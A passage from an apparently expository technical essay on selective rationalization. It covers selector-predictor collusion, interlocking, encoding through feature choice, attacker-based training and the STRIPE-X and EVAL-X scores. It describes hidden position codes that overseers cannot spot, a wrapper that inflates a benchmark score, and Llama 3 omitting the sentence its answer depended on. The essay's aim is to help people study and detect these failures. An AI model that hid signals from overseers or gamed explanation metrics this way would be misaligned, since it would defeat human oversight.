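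For a review of l words, X = (X1, …, Xl), the selector gives each word a probability of selection. Drawing from these probabilities produces a mask M, which is a row of ones and zeros, and the rationale Z is the review multiplied by the mask:

Z = (M1·X1, …, Ml·Xl)

Words marked 1 stay in, and words marked 0 become blanks. The predictor receives Z and estimates the label Y. Training adjusts the selector and predictor together to bring the estimate closer to the true label, but provides no information about which words are the right ones to select.

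If accuracy were the only goal, the selector could pass on the whole review. Lei and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

λ1 · Σ Mt + λ2 · Σ |Mt − Mt−1|

The first sum counts the selected words. The second counts the places where the selection starts or stops, so one continuous phrase gets a smaller penalty than the same number of scattered words. λ1 and λ2 weight the two sums. Later versions usually set a target length, such as 10% of the text, and penalize departures from it.

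Later researchers describe the goal as finding the rationale Z that has the highest mutual information with the label Y, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The selector can't change H(Y), so maximizing I(Y;Z) means minimizing H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the rationale. Nobody can calculate H(Y|Z) directly for real texts, so training minimizes the cross-entropy instead, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label. Cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z) plus a term for the predictor's errors, and that term is zero for a perfect predictor.

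This objective does not depend on why a rationale is informative, so a phrase of praise and an arbitrary signal score the same if the predictor can infer the label equally well from either.

The first results were still encouraging. People had labelled the sentences in 994 reviews by aspect. Of the words that the selector chose for appearance, 96% were in sentences about appearance. The figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A competing method, which ranked words by a neural network's attention weights, reached 81%, 88% and 65%. Lei and colleagues had also noticed that the ratings for different aspects were strongly correlated (0.64 on average), so praise for the taste could help predict the rating for appearance. For each aspect, they picked a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which this correlation was weaker. Much of the later research uses these subsets.

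### Collusion

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an extreme example of a selector passing the label to the predictor through its choice of words. The selector shows only the first word of a negative review and only the last word of a positive one, so the predictor can be right every time by checking which position is filled. The rationale is as short as possible and sufficient for the prediction, but it does not explain why the review is negative or positive. The paper calls this degeneration, and others call it collusion between the selector and the predictor. It is possible whenever the selector can work out the label itself.

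The paper reports signs of the same thing in practice. The researchers trained the 2016 design on passages about appearance alone, with the selector limited to about 20% of the words. It tended to pick color words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most descriptions of a beer's appearance begin with its color, so the two parts could have come to use some colors to signal positive and others to signal negative. Accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full passages. These examples are suggestive at best, because color can also be a real reason for a rating, as in one reviewer's complaint about a "washed out yellow color".

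Stronger evidence came from the words the selector left out. The researchers trained a third component, the complement predictor, to guess the label from those words alone. If the selector has found the evidence, the remaining words should be of little use. They also built a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose words, which makes collusion easier. With about eight words per passage, its predictor was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a model given the full text. But the complement predictor was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% when the selected words were random. The trained selector had thus left out at least as much of the evidence as a random choice would, even though its own predictor was almost as accurate as the model with the full text.

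The proposed remedy rewarded the selector for keeping the complement predictor's accuracy low. This reduced the complement predictor's accuracy to 73.6%, while the main predictor's accuracy fell by less than two points.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, doubted that this was enough. A selector could include all the relevant evidence and add a signal, such as one extra word at the start, and the predictor could use only the signal. Including all the evidence would even make the signal harder to notice. In their view, a rationale explains a prediction only if people also understand how the selector chose it.

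Researchers replaced single words in sentences from movie reviews with others of similar meaning (such as "story" with "narrative") and kept the cases in which the model's prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 34% of these cases for one model and 23% for another. In the first model, which was the more accurate, over 70% of the changes involved a word other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales with the original and altered sentences for ten of a model's decisions. They got 45 of 80 right, about as many as guessing would give. These results mean that an overseer who reads rationales would be unlikely to spot a hidden signal, but they don't prove that there is one, because a selector can be unpredictable without colluding.

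### Interlocking

The two parts can also get stuck on poor evidence without any code between them. In 2021, Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, explained how. Suppose a review has two sentences, and the first is the better guide to the label. If the selector happens to start with the second sentence, the predictor learns to read only that one. Its errors would then be large if the selector switched to the first sentence, so training keeps the selector where it is. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both parts want the loss, or prediction error, to be small:

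| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lower right corner has a loss of 2. Changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. The loss also rises if the selector changes gradually. If the selector shows the first sentence with probability p, the average loss is 2 + 8p with one predictor and 20 − 19p with the other. As p goes from 0 to 1, the lower of these two losses rises from 2 to 7.3, at p = 2/3, and then falls to 1. Training that only ever lowers the loss therefore cannot get from 2 to 1.

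The same problem arises with other numbers. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in p. If the predictor is always the best one for the current p, the loss at each p is the lowest value on any of these lines, so the curve can bend downward but never upward. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always shows the same sentence. Yu and colleagues prove the general result that the loss is concave in the selector's probabilities.

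To see whether real models get stuck, they trained a predictor for twenty rounds on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained both the selector and the predictor to predict the palate rating. The selector chose the first sentence in every test review, although that sentence contained the relevant passage in only 0.2% of them. Accuracy was still 75.6%. In a second experiment, they put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, and the mark agreed with the label in 80% of cases. For the aroma rating, the selector chose the sentence with the mark 99.9% of the time, and the predictor was right in 83.3% of reviews.

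Neither experiment shows a selector creating a correlation, because both correlations were already in the data. A beer's appearance is related to its palate, and the researchers had tied the punctuation to the label themselves. In both experiments, the selector used a weak correlation when a stronger one was available.

To reduce this problem, Yu and colleagues added a second predictor that reads the whole text, with each part weighted by its probability of selection, so that a sentence the selector rarely shows can still influence training. In the punctuation experiment, the selector then chose the first sentence 29.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. But after the twenty rounds of training on first sentences, the selector for palate still chose them 97% of the time. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, wrote that such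 fixes only lessen the problem, and proposed training the selector and predictor separately. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still lists interlocking as a common problem of the method.

### A correlation from the selector itself

Interlocking explains why training may stop at weak evidence. Liu and colleagues asked how training can arrive at something that is no evidence at all. They describe a review as containing the real rationale R and a number of trivial patterns T1, …, Tn, and the selector shows one of these parts. They conclude that training treats draws from P(Y,Z | g), which depend on the selector g, as if they came from P(Y,Z).

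If the selector shows one value of a trivial pattern, t+, more often from positive reviews than from negative ones, then P(Y=1 | Z=t+, g) > P(Y=1), as with "two nights" in the hotel example. Training can strengthen this effect. A small imbalance, perhaps an accidental result of the selector's starting values, trains the predictor to output "positive" for t+. The selector can then reduce the error by showing t+ from still more positive reviews, which increases the imbalance. This feedback could produce the hotel program's rule without anyone intending it.

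The argument is sound, but Liu and colleagues put the collider in the wrong place. In their causal diagram, the collider is the selector's trained parameters. Each training step calculates new parameters from the old ones, the pattern shown and the label, so arrows run from both T and Y to the parameters. They conclude that conditioning on the selector makes T and Y dependent, although the two are otherwise independent.

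This does not follow for a new review. The parameters were fixed before the review was written, so its wording and label could not have influenced them. The parameters are also the same for every review, so if T and Y are independent in new reviews, conditioning on the parameters leaves them independent, however the parameters came about. As in the hotel example, the collider is the decision to show T, which varies from review to review. The inequality above is still correct because the condition Z = t+ already includes the fact that the selector showed the pattern.

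The diagram does apply to the reviews used in training, because they influenced the parameters. Conditioning on the parameters can make the wording and labels of those reviews dependent, but machine learning already calls an association that holds in the training data and not in new data overfitting. An overseer needs to distinguish overfitting from a correlation that comes from the selection decision, because more training data reduces only overfitting.

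### The experiment with random words

The observation that prompted Liu and colleagues' work seems to show the effect directly. They trained a selector on reviews rated for aroma, rewarding it only for keeping about 10% of the text and not for accuracy, so it chose more or less random words. A predictor trained on these words was right about 95% of the time on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a predictor that had the full texts.

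To test whether the random words contained enough opinion to reveal the label, Liu and colleagues gave the same words to the predictor that had learned from full reviews. It was right only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that the first predictor was relying on trivial patterns that the selection had tied to the label. They found the same for appearance and palate.

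Memorization is a better explanation. There were 30,338 training reviews with an average length of 144 words, so a typical selection had about fourteen words. That is usually enough to tell one review from all the others, and a neural network can learn the labels of individual examples. Nothing rewarded the selector for matching words to labels. If the choice of words is unrelated to the label, then for any pattern that is also unrelated to the label, all four selection probabilities in the odds-ratio rule are equal and selection adds no association. An untrained network may favor some words by accident, but this is very unlikely to be enough to reach 95%.

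The results on new reviews support the same conclusion. The predictor trained on random words did badly on the validation set, a group of reviews kept out of training. If the selector had created the correlation, it should have appeared there too, because the same selector chose the words. Memorization would explain the poor result, since memorized labels don't help with new reviews. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, which they say simple trivial patterns easily cause, but this explanation implies that the patterns predicted the label only in the training data.

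The 58% is also hard to interpret, because a predictor that has always seen complete reviews may do badly when nine tenths of the words are missing, even if the remaining words are informative. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* includes a fairer comparison, using a classifier trained on randomly chosen words. For ratings of appearance, it was right 65.7% of the time with 10% of the words and 72.3% with 20%, compared with 87.6% for the full text. Random words therefore probably contain more real evidence than the 58% suggests, though far too little to reach 95%.

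So the experiment does not establish the effect it was meant to illustrate. A more informative test would have trained the selector for accuracy as usual, frozen it, and measured on new reviews whether patterns that are unrelated to the label in the full texts predict it in the selections.

### An attacker that looks for trivial patterns

Liu and colleagues built a method on this idea that does use a selector trained for accuracy. They add a second selector, the attacker, which picks its own words from the same review and passes them to the same predictor. The attacker is trained to make the predictor wrong by picking words from a negative review that the predictor will classify as positive, and vice versa.

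This would be easy in the hotel example. The predictor answers "positive" to "two nights", and half of the negative reviews that mention the number of nights contain that phrase, so the attacker only has to select it. An honest predictor, which relies on phrases such as "the staff were wonderful", is harder to fool because few negative reviews contain them. Liu and colleagues show that an attacker with no limits on how it selects can always reverse the meaning of a trivial pattern, but cannot exploit a phrase that never occurs in negative reviews. Real attackers are neural networks of limited ability, and most real phrases fall between these two extremes.

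Training alternates between two steps. In one, the attacker learns to fool the current predictor. In the other, the selector and predictor learn as usual, but the predictor is also trained to give every label equal probability when it receives the attacker's words, so it learns to treat them as noise. The attacker's selection also has to be short, but it need not be continuous, because Liu and colleagues expect trivial patterns to be scattered through the text.

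The method would work equally well against a first-word, last-word code. If selecting a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select one from a negative review. The method therefore cannot distinguish a signal in what the selected words are from a signal in the fact that they were selected.

An obvious objection is that many reviews contain both praise and complaints. In a positive review the attacker may find a real complaint, and the predictor would then learn to treat real complaints as noise. Liu and colleagues answer with a calculation. Let P1 be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain positive phrase and P2 the share of negative ones that do. If the selector shows the phrase from all the former and the attacker from all the latter, the predictor settles on a probability of

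q = 1 − P2 / (2·P1 + 2·P2)

that a review with this phrase is positive. As long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews, q is at least 0.75, so real praise still counts as praise.

But the formula also applies to phrases that are not real reasons. A trivial pattern is by definition equally common in both kinds of review, so P1 = P2 and q is exactly 0.75. The predictor therefore still relies on a trivial pattern, even with the additional goal, as long as the selector shows it only from positive reviews. However, the additional goal makes the selector's loss, −log2 q, higher for the trivial pattern than for better evidence. A phrase found in 50% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones has a q of 0.95 and a loss of 0.07 bits, compared with 0.42 bits for the trivial pattern. Without the attacker, q would be 1 and the loss zero for both, so training would not favor either.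 With the attacker, the selector can lower its loss by switching to the real phrase, provided that interlocking does not prevent the switch.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacker can be useful when it finds real opinions. If the label concerns a beer's appearance and the attacker finds a complaint about the taste, the predictor learns to disregard comments on taste. This may well improve the rationales, but it does not address correlations that the selector created.

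### What the attacks found

Liu and colleagues measured the problem by training an attacker alongside an ordinary selector and predictor, without the additional goal. On all three beer datasets, the attacker reversed the predictor's answer in a large majority of reviews. When they added the goal, the attacker's success rate dropped to around 50%.

The high success rate shows that a small selection of words could easily reverse the predictor's answers. Some of the reversals may have come from real complaints in positive reviews or praise in negative ones, rather than from trivial words. The drop to 50% matches the additional goal, since a predictor that gives both labels equal probability will be wrong about half the time. This shows that the training worked against this attacker, but a different one might still find patterns that this one missed.

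Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the rationales with passages that people had marked as relevant. Precision is the share of selected words that people had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the selector found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives these scores as percentages for the original design and the version with the attacker. In both, the selector chose about 10% of each text.

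| Dataset | F1, original | F1, with attacker | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer-Appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Beer-Aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 82.9 | 86.3 |
| Beer-Palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| Hotel-Location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Hotel-Service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Hotel-Cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 96.0 | 96.5 |

Rationales also improved by 0.9 to 7.6 points in all six further comparisons on the beer datasets, with 20% or 30% of the text selected. When Liu and colleagues added the attacker to a newer design, in which the selector and predictor share part of their network, the gains were mostly smaller, from 0.2 to 6.9 points.

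The original design's result on Hotel-Service shows most clearly why an overseer can't rely on a predictor's accuracy to judge its rationales. The predictor was right about 97.5% of the test reviews, but only about a third of the words in its rationales were ones that people considered relevant to the service. Memorization cannot explain the accuracy, because the test reviews were new.

But an F1 of 33.5 is better than it looks. People had marked 11.5% of the text, so picking words at random would have given a precision of about 11.5%, while the selector's precision was 34.2%. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Liu and colleagues trained on the same labels for comparison, reached an F1 of only 53.3.

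More importantly, a low F1 does not show whether the selector found a code or picked real opinions about something else. Guests who like the staff tend to like the rest of the hotel, so "lovely room" predicts the service rating fairly well. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in beer reviews. A reputable brand tends to make beer that both tastes and looks good, so comments on taste help predict the appearance rating, even though the reviewer based that rating on how the beer looked. This correlation is due to confounding and exists in the full reviews before any selection, but maximizing mutual information rewards the selector for using it.

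Liu and colleagues' own example of taste and appearance shows that the attacker acts against confounded features as well as trivial patterns. The gains in F1 are therefore evidence that the method produces better rationales, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from removing correlations that the selector had created. The beer data should contain less confounding, because Liu and colleagues used the subsets that Lei and colleagues had prepared. Some may remain, however, and the largest gain in the table is for the hotel data.

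The size of the gains is also uncertain. All the text experiments used a single random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training data. Liu and colleagues considered this sufficient because the method improved results in all twelve of their comparisons. That makes it unlikely that the method has no effect, but the comparisons are not independent, since several use the same reviews and all share the same seed. The starting values can also determine the outcome when interlocking is a risk. The experiments on two graph datasets used five seeds. F1 rose from 36.4 to 40.0 on one and from 43.2 to 44.6 on the other, while the standard deviations between seeds ranged from 2.5 to 3.8.

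Hotel-Service has 200 annotated reviews, so the fall in accuracy from 97.5% to 97.0% is a difference of one review. The annotated set for Beer-Appearance has 923 positive reviews and 13 negative ones, so the rise from 48.8 to 57.8 is almost no evidence about rationales for negative reviews. The baseline figures for the hotels come from an earlier paper by members of the same group, not from a new run. There seems to be no independent replication or published reply so far.

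A more direct test would be fairly simple. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in ordinary text classifiers, has a language model read batches of training texts without their labels and suggest surface patterns that should not matter for the task. Each suggestion comes with a short piece of code that checks whether a text has the pattern. The same checks could run on full reviews and on the rationales a selector shows. If a pattern is unrelated to the label in new reviews but predicts it among the rationales from those reviews, the selector has created the correlation. Liu and colleagues did not report such a count.

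## Can the choice of features carry the answer by itself?

A selector can lead a predictor to the right answer while showing it almost nothing relevant. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in L2X, a 2018 method that trains its selector and predictor together, like the systems in the previous section. They let the selector show the predictor only one pixel of each 784-pixel image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The predictor still named the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image.

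The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well, so most of the information must have come from the pixel's position. To check this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model on randomly chosen pixels, whose positions have nothing to do with the digit. When this model was given the pixels L2X picked, it was right 11.4% of the time, little better than guessing.

### Positions as a code

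The position of the selected patch carries the answer, as in the first-word, last-word code for reviews. For example, if the top corners of every cat and dog picture are white, the selector can show the left corner for a cat and the right corner for a dog. An overseer sees only white patches.

A selector needs more positions to encode more classes. With D features, there are D ways to select exactly one and one way to select none, so a selector that shows at most one feature can send D + 1 different signals. For MNIST, that gives 785 signals to encode ten digits. Jethani and colleagues study methods that train the selector and the predictor together and penalize each additional feature. They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and the number of classes K is no larger than D, the best selector under this objective shows at most one feature. The selection alone already tells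 the predictor the correct label, so further features would only add to the penalty.

A signal can also stand for a probability instead of a class, which extends the result to uncertain labels. Selecting at most n features allows

C(D,0) + C(D,1) + … + C(D,n)

signals, where C(D,i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. Two MNIST pixels give 307,721 signals, enough to convey very fine differences in confidence.

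### Hiding the feature that decides

A selector can also show relevant features but leave out the one that makes them relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain, where the more useful test can depend on troponin, a protein whose level in the blood rises after heart injury. If the level is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful.

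The selector can show the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so the selector never needs to show that result. A doctor who reads these rationales would not learn that troponin mattered, although it mattered for every patient.

Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a control-flow feature and describe the situation as a tree. The control-flow features determine the branch, and each branch ends in a different set of features that predicts the label. Training maximizes

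E[log q(y | shown features)] − λ · R(number of features shown)

where q is the predictor's probability for the true label y, R is a penalty that grows with the number of features, and λ is its weight. Showing the whole path through the tree and showing only the features at its end give the same first term, because the set at the end identifies the branch. The penalty is smaller without the control-flow features, so the best selector omits them.

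To test this, Jethani and colleagues used artificial data with eleven random features, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label. A correct rationale would always include the eleventh. L2X included it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE, another jointly trained method, in 38% to 47%. The theory predicts 0% for a perfectly trained selector. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's above-zero figures to incomplete training. L2X selects a fixed number of features, so it sometimes includes one it doesn't need.

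*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that a control-flow feature can disappear even when the branches do not end in different sets of features. In its example, a café's profits depend on different drinks above and below 20 °C. The selector shows the temperature on cold days and hides it on warm ones, so the predictor learns to treat a blank as "warm" and the selector avoids part of the penalty. A selector can therefore omit such a feature at least as often as its most common range occurs without losing accuracy.

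In the eleven-feature data, the two ranges are equally common, so this rate is 50%. INVASE included the deciding feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Ellinson and colleagues read these results as close agreement with their theory. But 50% is only one rate that a selector can achieve. Because the branches in these data end in different sets of features, a selector could also omit the deciding feature every time. When Ellinson and colleagues made the features slightly correlated, INVASE included it in only 6% of cases. The figures near 50% may therefore depend more on where training happened to stop than on the theoretical rate.

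### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, proposed a definition that covers both kinds of omission. Let x be the input and y the label. Let v be a set of features that the selector might pick, x_v the values of those features, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the selector picks exactly that set. Someone who sees a rationale learns the values, x_v = a, and also learns that E_v = 1. The selector is encoding if, for some set of rationales that has a positive probability of appearing, y and E_v are dependent given x_v = a. Among the cases with those values, the label then has a different distribution when the selector picks v:

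P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

A selector encodes only if the values of the features it picks leave some doubt about whether it would pick those features, and the fact that it did carries information about the label. A selector that always shows the same features therefore cannot encode. If a selector is not encoding, the values in its rationale predict the label as well as the values and the choice of features do together.

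Puli and colleagues illustrate the definition with three fair coins, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but it never shows c. Across all cases with a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. Among those cases, the probability is 0.9 when the selector shows a and 0.5 when it shows b.

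The definition also covers rationales that look reasonable. For example, a review might call the reviewer's day "terrible" and the film "not great". "Terrible" is generally the stronger sign of a negative opinion, so a selector that has already classified the review as negative might pick that word, even though it describes the day, not the film.

### Where encoding and collider bias differ

In the hotel example, v is the number phrase, its value is the spelling T, and E_v is the indicator S. T and the opinion Y are independent across all reviews. If Y did not depend on S once T is known, then P(Y | T, S=1) = P(Y | T) = P(Y), and the spelling would not predict the opinion among the shown reviews either. So any selector that makes an unrelated feature predict the label, as the matching selector does, is encoding.

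The reverse does not hold, because the selector that depends on Y alone is encoding but leaves the spelling and the opinion unassociated among the shown reviews. Both selectors have the same conditional mutual information, I(Y;S | T) = 0.53 bits, but the information in the fact of selection alone, I(Y;S), is zero for the matching selector. The definition by Puli and colleagues is therefore broader than one based on I(Y;S).

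The three-coin example has encoding but no collider bias between a and the label, because the selector's choice depends only on c and so is not a common effect of a and the label. Coin a predicts the label better in the cases where the selector shows it, and this relationship is real whenever c is 1. The rationale misleads because it leaves out that condition, and an overseer who applied the 90% figure to cases with c = 0 would be wrong.

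Collider bias can also occur without encoding if it affects two features instead of a feature and the label. Suppose a selector shows two spelling habits only when they agree. An overseer would see a perfect correlation between them, although they are independent in the full reviews. The selector's choice depends only on the values of these two features, so it adds no information about the label beyond those values. A test for encoding would therefore not detect this bias.

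### Scores that encoding can pass

Researchers often compare selectors by a numerical score, and Puli and colleagues examined whether three common ones penalize encoding.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the features that a selector marks as important, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall counts as a sign that the selector found the important features. In the coin example, the deletion leaves c and whichever of a and b did not matter. These don't predict the label, alone or together, so the new model can do no better than chance. The selector therefore gets the best possible score, although it never selected c.

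Another problem with ROAR is that the new model can pick up cues from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the score favors blurry selections. ROAR is still widely used.

Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as a version of ROAR that removes the selected features entirely instead of leaving blanks, and their proof for ROAR carries over. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which introduced FRESH, instead describes a separate classifier that trains only on the selected snippets. This classifier's score would not expose the coin selector either, because a classifier that repeats the one value it receives is right 90% of the time, the best possible accuracy even with all three coins.

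EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, was behind the 11.4% result for L2X. It trains an evaluator on inputs from which a coin flip has removed each feature with probability 0.5. Because the gaps are random, the evaluator cannot learn a code from them, and with enough data and capacity it learns the true P(y | x_v) for every set v. A selector's score is the average log probability that this evaluator gives to the true label:

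EVAL-X = E[log P(y | x_v = a)]

Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the highest possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. To reach that score, a selector must show values that predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of features can't add anything. But the guarantee applies only at the maximum, which selectors may not reach because they usually have to keep rationales short.

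If the coin selector may show only one value, it scores 0.9 · log 0.7 + 0.1 · log 0.3 = −0.44, using natural logarithms. A non-encoding selector that always shows *a* scores −0.61, and one that always shows *c* scores −0.69. EVAL-X therefore ranks the coin selector first, even though it encodes.

This is not obviously a mistake, because the encoding selector's values do predict the label better, and someone who wanted the most informative single value would choose it. Puli and colleagues require a good score to rank every non-encoding selector above every encoding one, even if the non-encoding selector always shows pure noise. That requirement is a choice about what matters, and an overseer who mainly wants to know whether a rationale hides something has reason to accept it.

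Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that simple encoding schemes can achieve the best EVAL-X scores. This seems to contradict the proof, but they describe EVAL-X as measuring accuracy and a related ranking measure, while the proof concerns log probabilities. In the coin example, the evaluator is right 90% of the time with the encoding selector's values, the same as with all three coins. Its log score is worse because it is less confident, at 0.7 instead of 0.9. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding selectors also tied with the best possible accuracy. An overseer who uses EVAL-X should therefore check the log score as well as accuracy.

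Hsia and colleagues also manipulated a different score, comprehensiveness, which measures how far a model's confidence falls when its rationale is removed. They added a wrapper to a film-review classifier. The wrapper detects inputs with missing words and changes the classifier's confidence only for those. The classifier's rationales and its answers to complete reviews stayed the same, but the score for one method of choosing rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best of the three real methods scored without it.

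A similar error, label leakage, can arise when a method picks features to support a particular class, especially if that class is the true label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found that an evaluator could predict better from features picked this way than from all the features. Some of the gain could come from errors in the evaluator, but the paper estimated that those errors were smaller than the gain.

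### STRIPE-X

To penalize encoding directly, Puli and colleagues subtract a measure of it from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ, where φ = E[I(E_v; y | x_v = a)]

φ is the average information that the choice of features adds about the label once the values are known. It is zero exactly when the selector is not encoding. A non-encoding selector keeps its EVAL-X score, which cannot be lower than the score for guessing from the label frequencies alone (−0.69 for two equally common labels). With a large enough α, an encoding selector ends up below that threshold.

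In the proof, α depends on the two selectors. No single α works for every pair, because a selector can encode an arbitrarily small amount. Puli and colleagues used α = 20 throughout. At that setting, an encoding selector with an EVAL-X score of −0.40 stays above the threshold if φ is below about 0.015.

They tested the scores, where higher is better, on images made of four patches. Two patches are red or blue, and the other two each contain a cat or a dog. The color determines whether the label comes from the upper or the lower animal.

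| What the selector shows | Encoding | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| color and the animal that determines the label | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| one of two color patches, depending on the predicted label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| the patch that best matches the predicted label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| the animal that determines the label, without the color | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

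ROAR gives two of the three encoding selectors the same score as the complete rationale in the first row. EVAL-X scores those two below the complete rationale but above the selector that always shows the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding selectors below −0.69.

For the selector in the last row, the margin is narrow because the estimate of φ is too low. If the colors and animals are equally common, the exact value of φ is 0.22, which would put the score below −4. The reported scores imply an estimate of (0.87 − 0.41) / 20 = 0.023, about a tenth of the exact value. The networks that estimate φ have to learn both to recognize the animals and how the selector chooses, and they can miss much of the encoding. A STRIPE-X score above the threshold is therefore weaker evidence than a score below it.

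### Film reviews and a language model

Puli and colleagues then tested rationales written by Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They generated 10,000 reviews from a template. Each review began with a sentence such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". The second sentence was either a confirmation ("that is it") or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The model had to judge the review's opinion of the film and list the words that explained its judgment.

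For the example above, the model listed only "hollow". When the second sentence called for a swap, it listed only "resplendent". In over 70% of the reviews, it picked the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined the correct adjective. The EVAL-X score for the five most common selections was −0.497 and φ was 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

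The model's choice of words clearly depended on a sentence that it did not list. Puli and colleagues stress that it encoded despite an instruction to include every word it had looked at. But the same prompt also included a request for as few words as possible, and the model may have prioritized brevity. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would still have left out the sentence without that request. There seems to be no published STRIPE-X test of a newer language model, and the 2026 experiments by Ellinson and colleagues used small networks trained for the purpose.

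### Taking the code away from the predictor

Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent the predictor from learning a code. Its predictor trains on inputs with randomly removed features, as the EVAL-X evaluator does. The selector then learns to pick a small set of features from which this predictor can infer the label. Showing a white corner for every cat would not help the predictor infer the label, because nothing in its training linked that corner to cats.

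For comparison, they also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimization method but trains both parts together. The table gives the results on MNIST.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its predictor trains in the same way as the evaluator. The gap between the two columns also reflects more than encoding. INVASE picked much the same pixels for every digit, so its selection could reveal little about which digit it was, and part of its drop may come from an evaluator that handles those pixels badly.

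A more independent check used chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 images by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method, BASE-X, had 2.29. In the artificial data with eleven features, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature. But on one dataset, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

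REAL-X can still encode when its rationales must be very short. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch in the cat and dog images, it behaved exactly like the selector in the last row of their table, selecting the right animal and leaving out the color. Its predictor cannot read the color from that choice, but the selector can still use the color to find the most informative patch. Separate training removes the reward for a code that only the predictor can decode, but the selector can still leave out information that its choice depends on.

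Ellinson and colleagues kept joint training but replaced each hidden feature with a random value from its usual range instead of a blank, so the predictor cannot easily detect which features the selector has hidden. Their method, Hide&Seek, included the deciding feature in a median of 100% of cases, the same as REAL-X, and in over 99% when the features were strongly correlated. Training and testing took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X.

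They argue that leakage becomes impossible if the filled-in inputs have the same distribution as real ones. But the inputs can look normal and still have a false relationship to the label. Suppose the hotel program replaces every hidden number phrase with "two nights" or "2 nights" at random. Among a thousand reviews, the predictor receives "two nights" 250 times from the selector and 250 times by chance. In the first group 225 reviews are positive, and in the second 125. Reviews with "two nights" would therefore still be positive 70% of the time, although both spellings remain equally common. Random replacement hides which features the selector chose, but it only weakens the association that selection has created between their values and the label. The REAL-X predictor would not learn this association, because it trains on randomly masked reviews, in which the spelling is unrelated to the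 opinion.

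## Can an auditor's own analysis create a false association?

An overseer can introduce collider bias even when the data are complete and the model is sound. Many audit methods compare cases that share the value of some feature. If that feature is a collider, the comparison creates a false association between its causes, as happened with Berkson's hospital records. Shapley values, a popular way to explain predictions, rely on many such comparisons.

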